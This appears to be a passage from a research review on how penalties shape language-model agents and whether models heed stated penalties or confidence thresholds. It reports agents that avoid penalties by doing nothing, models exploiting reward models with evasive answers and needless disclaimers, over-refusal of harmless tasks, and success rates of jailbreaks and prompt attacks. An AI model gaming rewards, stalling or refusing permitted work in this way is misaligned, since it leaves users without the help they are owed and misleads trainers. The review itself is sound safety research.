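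*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the usual reward for completing a task and adds a second signal for individual actions. Ordinary software checks each action against a list of rules. If an action breaks a rule, training penalises the piece of text that contained it, which makes the agent less likely to produce that action in the same situation. If an action meets a requirement, such as reading a file before changing it, that piece of text earns a credit. The full method also shows the agent a few scripted examples of good behaviour early on. Once the agent reliably follows the rules, training phases out the penalties and credits and keeps the reward for completing the task.

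Li and Shi first tried this on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One rule was not to repeat a request that somebody had just refused. Agents trained only on results solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the second signal broke no rules in almost all episodes, and their task success stayed high.

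They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands inside a container. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory tree or drop a database. The figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| | With penalty | Result only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
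| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and the agent did not achieve this by doing less. It is much harder to tell whether the penalty reduces task success. Average success was a fifth lower with the penalty, which is well within the variation between runs, but both agents failed about nine tasks in ten. Li and Shi acknowledge that the method still needs a test on a more capable model.

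The rules in these experiments are meant to be neutral, meaning that breaking one doesn't determine whether the task succeeds. If an agent can succeed either way, any penalty above zero makes success without a violation score higher than success with one. The size of the penalty starts to matter when following a rule lowers the chance of success, but Li and Shi don't report a comparison of different penalty sizes.

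### A charge for each attempt

A penalty on a command, unlike a penalty on the damage it causes, applies every time the agent runs the command, even when nothing goes wrong.

Penalizing every use of a risky command helps with rare harms, because the penalty applies even in groups of attempts where no damage occurs. Suppose a command destroys data once in a hundred uses and otherwise succeeds. If the damage itself scores 0, a penalty of 0.2 per use has the same expected effect as a penalty of 20 for each destroyed dataset, because 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.

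But to set a flat penalty for running a command, the designer has to know how likely the command is to do damage. If it destroys data 20% of the time, the equivalent flat penalty is 4, and a penalty of 0.2 would leave the command well worth running. A penalty for the damage itself lets the agent learn to tell safe uses from dangerous ones, while a flat penalty teaches it only what the designer already believed about the command, unless the rules take the circumstances into account.

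Penalties on actions can also train an agent that never succeeds at its task. When every attempt fails, GRPO learns nothing from a reward for results. Li and Shi tested this on software bugs that were too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model. When they rewarded only results, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. When they added a second signal, which gave credit for actions such as testing and editing and penalised habits such as rerunning a command that had just failed, the figure rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Some of that increase was inevitable, since the signal directly rewarded testing and editing. The penalised habits also became rarer, but the agent still fixed essentially no bugs.

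### Normalising the penalty separately

Li and Shi normalise the two signals separately before combining them, so that neither overwhelms the other. If they do this by dividing each signal by its standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, the size of the penalty cancels out of the penalty signal. What the agent learns then depends on how common violations are.

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four succeed and one breaks a rule. Suppose also that there is only one kind of penalty, that it applies to the whole attempt, and that the two signals have equal weight. After the division, successes score 2 points more than failures, and clean attempts score about 3 points more than the one with a violation, so a violation offsets about one and a half successes. If four attempts break the rule, both gaps are 2 points, and a violation offsets one success. Multiplying the penalty by ten doesn't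 change how many successes a violation offsets in either case.

This arrangement helps to remove the last few violations, because each one counts for more as violations become rarer. But a designer who considers one destroyed dataset as bad as 20 lost successes cannot express this through the penalty. They would have to set the relative weight of the two signals instead, and the weight they need would change as the agent improves. When several rules apply, the ratio between their penalties can still matter.

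### The inaction trap

Li and Shi found that an agent trained only on a penalty learns to stop trying. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. They penalized each step that produced an error and gave no reward for a finished proof or credit for progress. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because the surest way to avoid errors was to attempt nothing.

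The break-even formula predicts this for a penalty of any size. If finishing a proof earns no more than doing nothing, any chance of an error makes an attempt worse than doing nothing. The result therefore shows that an agent needs a reward for success, but not how large a penalty it can tolerate once it has one. In the logic puzzles where Mohamadi and colleagues reported a collapse at a penalty of 20, by contrast, the model earned 1 for a correct answer.

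Adding a reward for progress did not reliably solve the problem. Of three runs that combined it with the error penalty, two collapsed and one reached perfect success. All the runs with the progress reward but no penalty kept working. Li and Shi trust only this pattern, not the exact success rates, because the results varied so much.

An agent trained in simulated airline customer service also fell into the trap when the rules had little to do with what customers needed. One rule required the agent to confirm before making certain calls, and the agent complied by never making them. Rules based on the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse if training phased them out early. Even these rules worked no better than training on results alone, because many of the remaining mistakes were about which permitted change the customer wanted.

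Li and Shi recommend penalising only specific actions, never a lack of progress. An agent penalised for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by taking no steps. The recommendation is sensible for most tasks, but it means that only the reward for results can discourage harmful waiting, such as letting a disk fill up.

Rewards alone also cannot teach a safe behaviour that the model never tries. In one test, an agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped these steps, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its prompt explained the rule, so it never received the reward for reading it. Every method based only on rewards failed completely, but one demonstration was enough for the model to succeed on every new example. A developer who wants an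 agent to check for backups may similarly have to show it how before adjusting any penalty.

Li and Shi argue that penalties should come from fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter agent, rule-based penalties reduced violations to 0.38 per episode, compared with 0.94 when the same model judged its own actions. The self-judging model caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms, and Li and Shi blame these for its failure. This fits the earlier calculation that false alarms can make safe actions unprofitable, though the evidence is limited. Li and Shi call the rules decisive in all three runs, but average task success was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which one perfect run and two complete failures would produce.

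Li works at Pine AI, whose agent makes phone calls and handles customer service for its users. The method is meant for agents like that, but all the experiments used substitutes for such calls. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while the two authors directed and reviewed the work by voice.

### Penalties on search queries

An agent that can search the web may find dangerous material that it would not have produced from memory. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on three sets of harmful requests. On one of them, StrongREJECT (313 requests), Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers 14% of the time without search and 27% with it. After training that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions, the rate rose to 36%.

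They then mixed harmful requests into the training. An unsafe answer to one of these requests scores −1.5, while a safe answer scores from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is. For example, a curt refusal gets 1, and a safe answer with useful legal information might get 4. A separate signal rewards safe search queries and penalises unsafe ones.

The answer scores seem to favor trying even when the risk of an unsafe answer is high. Suppose the agent can refuse for a guaranteed 1 point or try for a fuller answer, which scores −1.5 if it is unsafe. If a safe version would score 4, trying has the higher expected score as long as the chance of an unsafe answer is below 3/5.5, or about 55%. If a safe version would score only 2, the limit is about 29%.

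The trained agent was far safer than those limits require. Zhan and colleagues also trained versions without the search signal, and versions in which every safe answer scored 4. This flat reward removes any reason to take a risk, because a refusal already gets the maximum score. The table shows harmful answers on the three test sets and the average helpfulness of safe answers on the first set, RRB.

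| Reward for safety | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Helpfulness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.55 |
| Flat, no search signal | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.84 |
| Graded, no search signal | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.42 |
| Flat, with search signal | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.81 |
| Graded, with search signal | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.69 |

Comparing the second and third rows comes close to testing the effect of the gaps between outcomes' scores. Unsafe answers score −1.5 in both, but under the graded reward the agent can gain up to 3 points by attempting something better than a refusal. Harmful answers were more common under the graded reward on all three sets, as the break-even rule predicts. They still made up less than a tenth of the total, probably because the agent could usually be helpful without coming close to an unsafe answer.

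Adding the search signal brought harmful answers back down without reducing helpfulness, although the rewards and penalties involved are tiny. After weighting, the first safe query adds 0.01 to the reward and the first unsafe one subtracts 0.035. An unsafe query that improved the answer's expected score by 0.04 would still raise the total reward. The signal may work because it arrives when the agent chooses the query, while the answer's score comes only at the end and reflects everything the agent did. If so, the timing of a penalty can matter more than its size. Zhan and colleagues tried several weights for the signal and found that results were not very sensitive to them. But the weight changes the reward for safe queries and the penalty for unsafe ones together, so this doesn't show the effect of the penalty alone.

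The agent also learned to search less on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, doing so 5% of the time, compared with 69% after training on correct answers alone. Its accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. Blocking unsafe queries without further training reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT only from 36% to 31%, because the agent could still give a harmful answer without those queries.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the harmful rate on WildTeaming, a set of requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, was still 49%. The model that judged safety in the tests also supplied the training scores, so the agent may have learned some harmful behaviour that the judging model fails to detect.

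### Judges that compare whole runs

A judge can also compare complete runs, which removes the need to choose a penalty. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that plan, may carry out an explicit safety check, and then act or refuse. The agent attempts each task four times. The judge, a language model, compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, so its score ranges from 0 to 3.

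This score doesn't measure how bad the worst attempt was. Suppose three attempts complete a task equally well and the fourth is a little careless. The fourth loses every comparison and gets 0, while the others get 2 each. If the fourth had instead deleted a customer database, the scores would be the same.

Counting wins also fixes the break-even probability at 50%, at least if the judge looks only at outcomes. Suppose the agent must choose between stopping and running a command that succeeds with probability p and otherwise does harm. Running the command wins with probability p against an attempt that stopped, and has an even chance against another attempt that ran it, counting a tie as half a win. Whatever the other attempts do, running the command has the higher expected score when p is above 50%. A penalty of 1 leads to the same choice, even if the harm is catastrophic. Joppen and Fürnkranz's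 first algorithm also follows this rule.

The judge can avoid this by looking at how the agent behaved. Because it sees the whole run, it can rank an agent that stopped above one that ran a dangerous command without checking and got lucky. It is then, in effect, comparing gambles, and its rankings imply a penalty. Nobody chose that penalty, which depends on the judge model and a short prompt. A developer could find its size only by showing the judge runs with known odds.

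Agarwal and colleagues argue for comparisons mainly because a single score tends to hide how early an agent refuses. An agent that refuses a malicious instruction immediately may end in a similar state to one that follows it for several steps before giving up. They argue that a direct comparison brings out the difference. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5 7B both ways. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, the harm score was 0.14 with single scores and 0.09 with comparisons. Attacks that placed malicious instructions in the prompt succeeded 51% of the time with single scores and 42% with comparisons.

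This is good evidence that their judge was more useful when it compared runs. But a designer could still make numerical rewards reflect timing by scoring an early refusal higher than a late one. The result doesn't show that severity is unimportant.

Across three models, the results depended on how cautious the original model was.

| Model | Harm score on harmful tasks | Refusals of harmless tasks | Successful prompt attacks |
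|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

Before training, Phi-4 refused nearly half of harmless tasks. Training made it much more useful and somewhat less safe. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as correcting each model's main weakness. Whether the trade was worthwhile for Phi-4 depends on how many refusals of harmless tasks are as bad as one harmful action. Comparisons were supposed to remove the need to choose that number.

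The other terms in their reward also use fixed numbers. A run gets up to 2 points for correct format and loses 1 point per 400 tokens beyond the first 400 in any turn. A run with a single turn of 1,600 tokens loses 3 points, which equals the difference between winning every comparison and losing every one.

### When helpfulness offsets harm

Developers of chat models often train one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score harmlessness, then add the two scores. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, point out that a high helpfulness score can then offset a low harmlessness score. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both total 2, so training rewards the helpful but harmful answer as much as the less helpful,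 safe one.

Their remedy borrows from economics, where models of consumption usually assume that an extra loaf of bread matters more to somebody who has none. They choose a threshold and reshape the score on each side of it. Below the threshold, they multiply the shortfall by a slope, which makes low scores worse. Above it, they use a curve that flattens out, so further improvements count for less. In the version they recommend, only the harmlessness score r changes. The threshold is 0 and the slope is 2:

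- r above 0 becomes ln(r + 1)
- r at or below 0 becomes 2r

The harmful answer now scores 5 − 6 = −1, and the safe one scores 1 + ln 2, or about 1.7.

The curve can also change which way of answering has the higher average score. Suppose one way is equally likely to have a harmlessness score of 3 or −1, and another always scores 0.5. The risky one has the higher average, at 1. After the transformation, it averages 0.5 × ln 4 − 0.5 × 2, or about −0.3, while the safer one scores higher, at about 0.4.

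A harmful answer can still win, but it needs a higher helpfulness score than before. If it scored 8 for helpfulness, its total would be 2, and it would win again. The economic conditions that inspired the method require losses to count for more and more as the score approaches its minimum, but here the slope is constant below the threshold. A stronger version transforms both scores. With the same settings for each, the harmful answer would need a helpfulness score of about 1,600 to match the safe one.

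Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained one Gemma 2B model with the transformed harmlessness score and another with a plain sum, and a language model compared their answers. On harmlessness, the model trained with the transformed score won about 34% of comparisons, lost 11% and tied 55%. The headline figure, a 75% win rate, excludes ties. The two models were about equally helpful.

They also varied the slope, so this is one of the few training experiments to change the size of a penalty for harm. The threshold is 0 in all the figures below, which count a tie as half a win, so 0.50 means no difference from the plain sum.

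| Slope below the threshold | Harmless, with curve | Helpful, with curve | Harmless, no curve | Helpful, no curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Raising the slope from 2 to 3 made the model less harmless in both versions, although theory predicts that a steeper slope would make it more harmless. Without the curve, the steeper slope produced a model clearly worse than the one trained on the plain sum. Helpfulness did not fall, though the steeper penalty might have reduced it.

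One possible cause is that Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained on prompts from a helpfulness dataset but tested harmlessness on a different one. Dangerous requests may have been too rare in training for the slope to have a consistent effect. The models may also have learned to exploit the reward models. Those trained on the plain sum often evaded simple questions or added medical disclaimers to advice about hot dog toppings, and changing the reward may have changed which tricks scored well. Differences between training runs could also be large. The reported standard errors of about 0.01 are the size expected from 2,000 test prompts, so they probably don't include this variation. A developer could not rely on a larger penalty to make a model like this safer, although these results don't show that penalty size has no effect.

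### Training against the worst outputs

With separate scores, a developer can also limit harm instead of subtracting it. Chittepu and colleagues compared a limit on the average harm score with their own method, which trains the model to improve on a reference model across the whole distribution of harm scores and can give more weight to the worst outputs. They trained Qwen2.5 3B three times with each of several weightings. A cost model trained on people's comparisons scored the harmfulness of each answer.

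| Training | Share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers only | 55% |
| Limit on average cost | 93% |
| New method, equal weights | 92% |
| New method, weight on a single high quantile (VaR) | 88% |
| New method, weight on the worst cases (CVaR) | 97% |

Adding any limit on cost produced most of the improvement. Moving the weight to the worst cases then cut unsafe answers from 7% to 3%, while equal weights brought no gain. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than the model trained with a limit on average cost, but a lower cost among its worst answers, which is the trade-off expected from its objective. It was also less helpful. VaR, which does not account for how bad results are beyond its cut-off, did worst of the new versions and varied most between runs.

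Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to guide training and to judge which answers were safe. For a more independent test, they used HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The CVaR version won 29% of comparisons against the average-limit model and lost 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Another weighting, which increases smoothly towards the worst outputs, had a clearer lead, winning 30% and losing 21%. All the versions with a cost limit easily beat the model trained only to imitate examples.

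The comparison doesn't show whether a stricter limit on average cost would have worked as well. Chittepu and colleagues set the ordinary method's limit on average cost at −10 and required their own method to achieve an improvement of 10 over a reference model whose average cost was about 0. These requirements are similar if all answers are weighted equally. They differ if all the weight is on the worst answers, and a CVaR limit can then act like a tighter limit on the average. Training the ordinary method at several limits would show how much of the gain comes from focusing on the worst answers.

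The safe shares also count every unsafe answer equally. A model that gives one set of instructions for a weapon gets the same score as one that makes a single rude remark. The cost model assigns different numbers to the two, but it learned them from comparisons, which, as the Bradley–Terry example showed, carry very little information about how much worse the most severe outcomes are. Giving more weight to the tail therefore makes training rely most on the least reliable of these numbers.

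### Varying the penalty at fixed odds

None of these experiments changes the penalty while holding the chance of harm fixed. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' tests, the chance of a harmful answer was unknown and changed as the model learned. Zhan and colleagues came closer by changing what a safe answer could earn, but their agent chose among answers whose risks differed and were not measured. On Li and Shi's rule-based tasks, an agent often didn't have to risk the penalty to earn the reward for success.

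For a direct test, researchers could build a simulated server where the server command destroys data in exactly 20% of runs, with nothing to indicate which ones, and where stopping always earns 0. They would train separate agents with penalties of 1, 3, 5 and 20. An agent that responds to the size of the penalty should run the command at 1 and 3 and stop at 5 and 20. Repeating the test with harm rates of 5% and 40% would show whether the switching point moves to penalties of 19 and 1.5, as the formula predicts.

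A training algorithm that divides by the standard deviation could hide the penalty, as it did in the experiments on wrong answers. The agents would also need to keep trying both options long enough to learn what each is worth. At a 20% harm rate, a group of eight attempts that all run the command contains at least one harm 83% of the time. At a 1% harm rate, the figure is 8%, so an agent might learn that the command is safe before it receives a penalty.

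## Behaviour tests: do models respond to stated penalties?

Researchers can tell a trained model how many points it will get for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, then ask it questions and compare its choices with the break-even rule. Changing the penalty only requires editing the prompt, so they can test the same model on the same questions under many penalties.

### Four scoring schemes

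Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way. (A different team, also led by a Wu, trained models on random confidence targets.) Each question had four possible answers, and refusing always scored 0. If a right answer earns r and a wrong one loses w, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above w/(r + w).

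| Right | Wrong | Break-even chance | Penalty with success worth 1 | Expected points from a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 89% | 8 | −5.75 |
| 1 | −4 | 80% | 4 | −2.75 |
| 4 | −1 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | −1 | 11% | 0.125 | 1.25 |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so in the last two rows the model should answer every question, including those it knows nothing about.

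The questions came from medical licensing exams (MedQA), a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and a set of graduate-level science problems (GPQA). The table below gives average scores for the six models on two of these sets. A perfect score is 1, and refusing every question scores 0.

| Prompt | MedQA, 1 and −8 | MedQA, 8 and −1 | GPQA, 1 and −8 | GPQA, 8 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No points, no option to refuse | −0.62 | 0.80 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
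| Points and an option to refuse | −0.57 | 0.79 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| The same, with three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | 0.80 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| A separate call for each step | −0.16 | 0.76 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

The first row implies that the models got about 82% of MedQA questions and 48% of GPQA questions right. A model that needs to be 89% sure before answering should refuse a large share of the GPQA questions. Telling the models the points raised their average GPQA score only from −3.66 to −3.47, so they kept answering questions they had little chance of getting right.

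Wu and colleagues also tried two extreme scoring schemes on GPQA. In one, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never beat refusing. The models refused only 6–42% of the questions. In the other, a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, and the models still refused some. Neither scheme requires a model to estimate its chance of being right, because one option never scores worse than the other.

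### Splitting the decision into steps

To choose well, a model has to answer the question, judge how likely its answer is to be right, and weigh the points. Listing these steps in a single prompt seldom helped, but giving each step its own call helped when the penalty was high. The first call produced an answer, the second a confidence in that answer, and the third a decision based on the confidence and the points. With separate calls, the models also wrote out an expected-value calculation far more often.

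GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05 at a penalty of 8, but only from −1.41 to −1.12 at a penalty of 4. This is odd because the same choices can't score worse under a smaller penalty, so GPT-4o would have scored at least −0.05 at a penalty of 4 if it had repeated its choices from the penalty of 8. The most likely explanation is that the second call returned a confidence between 80% and 89% for many answers, which is high enough to answer at a penalty of 4 but not at 8. GPT-4o was right only about half the time on these questions, so it could have done the arithmetic correctly with a confidence estimate that was far too high.

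Wu and colleagues found that the quality of the confidence estimate affects the final score. When the second call saw the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer, its confidence was less accurate. Withholding the reasoning improved the final score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Separate calls lowered scores when the penalty was low, because the models refused questions on which even a guess would have gained points on average. With 8 points for a right answer, GPT-4o mini's score on GPQA fell from 0.32 to 0.14. Wu and colleagues suggest removing the option to refuse in such cases. This works for an exam with a known scoring scheme, but a developer who removed an agent's option to stop would have to be very sure that the penalty was that low.

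Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the same difficulty on GPQA. At a penalty of 8, using separate calls raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23, but both would still have scored higher by refusing every question. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### A reward for "I don't know"

Wu and colleagues fix the score for abstaining at 0 in their tests, while *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also varies that score. Its prompts asked for an answer and a confidence, and a model that replied "I don't know" also had to give its best guess, which shows whether it had withheld a right answer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ, the break-even chance of being right is (γ + β)/(1 + β).

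The table compares this chance with the share of questions two models answered on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts. A dash means the prompt gave no points for abstaining, which the calculation treats as 0.

| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Break-even chance | GPT-5 mini answered | GPT-4o mini answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / – | 0% | 87.8% | 69.8% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% | 61.3% |
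| 1 / 0 / 0.4 | 40% | 76.4% | 64.8% |
| 1 / −1 / – | 50% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.6 | 60% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 62.1% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 61.4% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 61.2% |

Both models answered fewer questions when the prompt gave points for "I don't know", but the number of points hardly mattered. GPT-4o mini answered between 61% and 65% of questions under every scheme that gave such points, although the break-even chance ranged from 20% to 90%. GPT-5 mini even answered fewer questions at a break-even chance of 20% than at 50%, because only the 20% prompt gave points for "I don't know".

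These choices lost a lot of points. In the last row, GPT-5 mini got 60% of its answers right, so it averaged 0.2 points per answer, while abstaining would have earned 0.8. Over all the questions it averaged about 0.41 points, roughly half of what it would have earned by abstaining every time.

GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern with more extreme payoffs. When abstaining earned 0.4 points, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 lifted the break-even chance of success from 70% to 99.4%, but the model still answered about 69% of the questions. When the prompt offered 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer, abstaining was always the better choice. The reported error rates imply that the model still answered about 43% of questions.

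By contrast, five general principles without any numbers, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, reduced the share answered from 69% to 56% at the same points. (It is unclear which model this was. Zong and colleagues call it GPT-5 mini, but their appendix gives the name under which they accessed it as GPT-5.5.)

### A stated threshold and a line about the reply

When a prompt gives the penalty in points, the model has to work out the break-even chance itself. Moon removed that step by stating the confidence target in the prompt and telling the model to abstain below it. In half the prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows average abstention for the 12 versions of small open models.

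| Confidence target | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every target, and by 50 points with no target. Raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention slightly in both columns. Other wording changes also had more effect than the target. Two paraphrases of the rule with a 75% target led to 35% and 10% abstention, and a sentence that only permitted abstaining, with no target, led to 55%.

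A flat abstention rate doesn't prove that a model ignored the target. A model that estimates its chance of being right at below 50% on nearly every question should abstain on nearly all of them at every target, and a 93% abstention rate can rise only a little. But four larger or different models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the extra line, and the higher target raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

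Moon also looked for reversals, such as abstaining at a target of 75% and answering the same question at 90%. No fixed estimate of the odds can justify both choices. Without the extra line, reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for the worst model version. The target could conceivably have changed the model's estimate, and some reversals may be noise.

According to Moon, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* similarly found that the models' abstention rate barely changed as the stated penalty rose, and that applying a threshold to their reported confidence afterwards improved their scores.

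### Models that did follow a threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a much stronger response. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions of fact, with instructions to abstain below a threshold that they raised from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Abstention rose with the threshold in GPT-4o, and the threshold had about as much influence on its choices as its confidence did. (They had measured confidence earlier, from the probabilities the model gave to the four options, and rescaled it to match its accuracy.)

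GPT-4o's choices still differed a good deal from the instruction. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula for the threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A model that followed the instruction would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold reached its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%, so it often abstained when the instruction required an answer. At 100% confidence, the formula gives a switching threshold of 82%. Below about 54% confidence, it gives a negative number, so GPT-4o would usually abstain even at a threshold of 0. Consistent with this, Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

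A model that gave its confidence and the threshold equal weight would have a multiplier of 1. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B, so a single correction to the stated threshold would not work for all four models.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They compared its internal activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence helps to cause the decision whether to answer, at least when the prompt encourages caution, but it doesn't show that the model compares its confidence with the right threshold.

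### Why the results conflict

Moon's study and the one by Kumaran and colleagues both put a threshold in the prompt, so the difference between points and thresholds cannot explain why their results disagree. Model size might explain some of the disagreement, since Moon's main models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and Kumaran and colleagues' four models have 27 billion or more. But Moon also tested two 32-billion-parameter models, and with the extra line, their abstention rate rose by only one percentage point between targets of 50% and 90%.

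Wording is the better explanation, because Gemma 3 27B gave both results under different prompts. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, Gemma's abstention followed the threshold closely. They also left Llama 70B out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time when it was free to choose. The study therefore shows that some models can respond to a threshold under a suitable prompt, but it is much weaker evidence of how often models do so with an untuned prompt.

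The tests also cover different ranges of thresholds. One runs from 0% to 100%, which includes thresholds at which no model should abstain and others at which almost every model should. Moon's main comparison runs from 50% to 90%. A model that roughly distinguishes "low" from "high" would respond much more in the first test.

Studies also disagree partly because they score models differently. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, yet at targets of 75% and 90% all four scored below a model that always abstained. These models would count as responsive in a study that measured abstention rates but as failures in one that measured points. Both descriptions are accurate, because a model can abstain more as the target rises and still abstain far too little.

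### Three causes of a wrong choice

A model that answers when it should abstain may have overestimated its chance of being right. It may have estimated that chance well but not worked out the threshold set by the points. Or it may have had both numbers and not acted on them. Each cause needs a different remedy. A test can separate them by giving the model the estimate, the threshold, or both.

| What the prompt supplies | Example | Possible causes of a wrong choice |
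|---|---|---|
| A question and points | Wu and colleagues, main test | Estimate, threshold or action |
| A question and a threshold | Kumaran and colleagues | Estimate or action |
| Points and known odds | Wu and colleagues, gambling test | Threshold or action |
| A threshold and a stated probability | Moon, second test | Action |

In the gambling test, Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a choice among four boxes, so the chance of winning was clearly 25%. When a win added no points and a loss took one away, the models refused 93–99% of the time, compared with 6–42% with real questions. They also nearly always refused at penalties of 4 and 8. So the models could weigh points when that was all they had to do. But the test is fairly easy, because 25% is far below the 80% and 89% thresholds for those penalties, so a rough sense that the bet is bad would be enough.

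In a finer test, Moon showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and gave the target. Moving the target from 50% to 90% should change the decision when the stated probability is 60–85%, but not when it is 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon scored the difference between these two cases, with 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the target. The 12 small model versions averaged 0.037. Without a question in the prompt, the average rose to 0.182, and three versions, all from the Tulu 3 family, scored between 0.30 and 0.51.

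This may not isolate the failure to act in every model. Each model was given both numbers, but some, including the Tulu 3 family, gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so a poor estimate could still have affected their choices.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the test with stated probabilities, which suggests that they can apply a target to a number. But when they had to judge their own answers, the higher target raised their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Their estimates may have been poor, for example near 100% confidence in almost every answer, or the models may not have used their estimates.

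Researchers can also measure how many points models lose through bad decisions by having software decide instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the probability it gave to "yes" into a realistic chance of being right, and had ordinary software use the target to decide whether to answer. At a target of 50%, with 1 point for a right answer and 0.5 for abstaining, the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line earned 0.025 points per question more than always abstaining, while the software's decisions earned 0.092 more. Answering every question the model would get right and abstaining on the rest would have earned 0.237 more.

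The gap between 0.092 and 0.237 comes from not knowing which answers are right. The smaller gap between 0.025 and 0.092 comes partly from bad decisions and partly from the conversion, which used the correct answers to the same questions to fix the models' estimates. When Moon fitted the conversion on a different question set, TriviaQA, and applied it to PopQA at a target of 75%, the software did worse than always abstaining.

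Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the failure to act inside ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that had no known answer or lacked the information needed to answer them, and stated no points. Just before the model wrote its first word, they measured how much more strongly it favoured starting an answer than starting an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

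Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. They then amplified some of these components by a factor α. This α is unrelated to a penalty, a confidence target or the α in CVaR, so a result at α = 1,000 is not a high-stakes test. When they amplified the components that favour answering by a factor of ten, nearly all mistaken abstentions disappeared, but amplifying those that favour abstaining left mistaken answers largely unchanged, even at a factor of 1,000.

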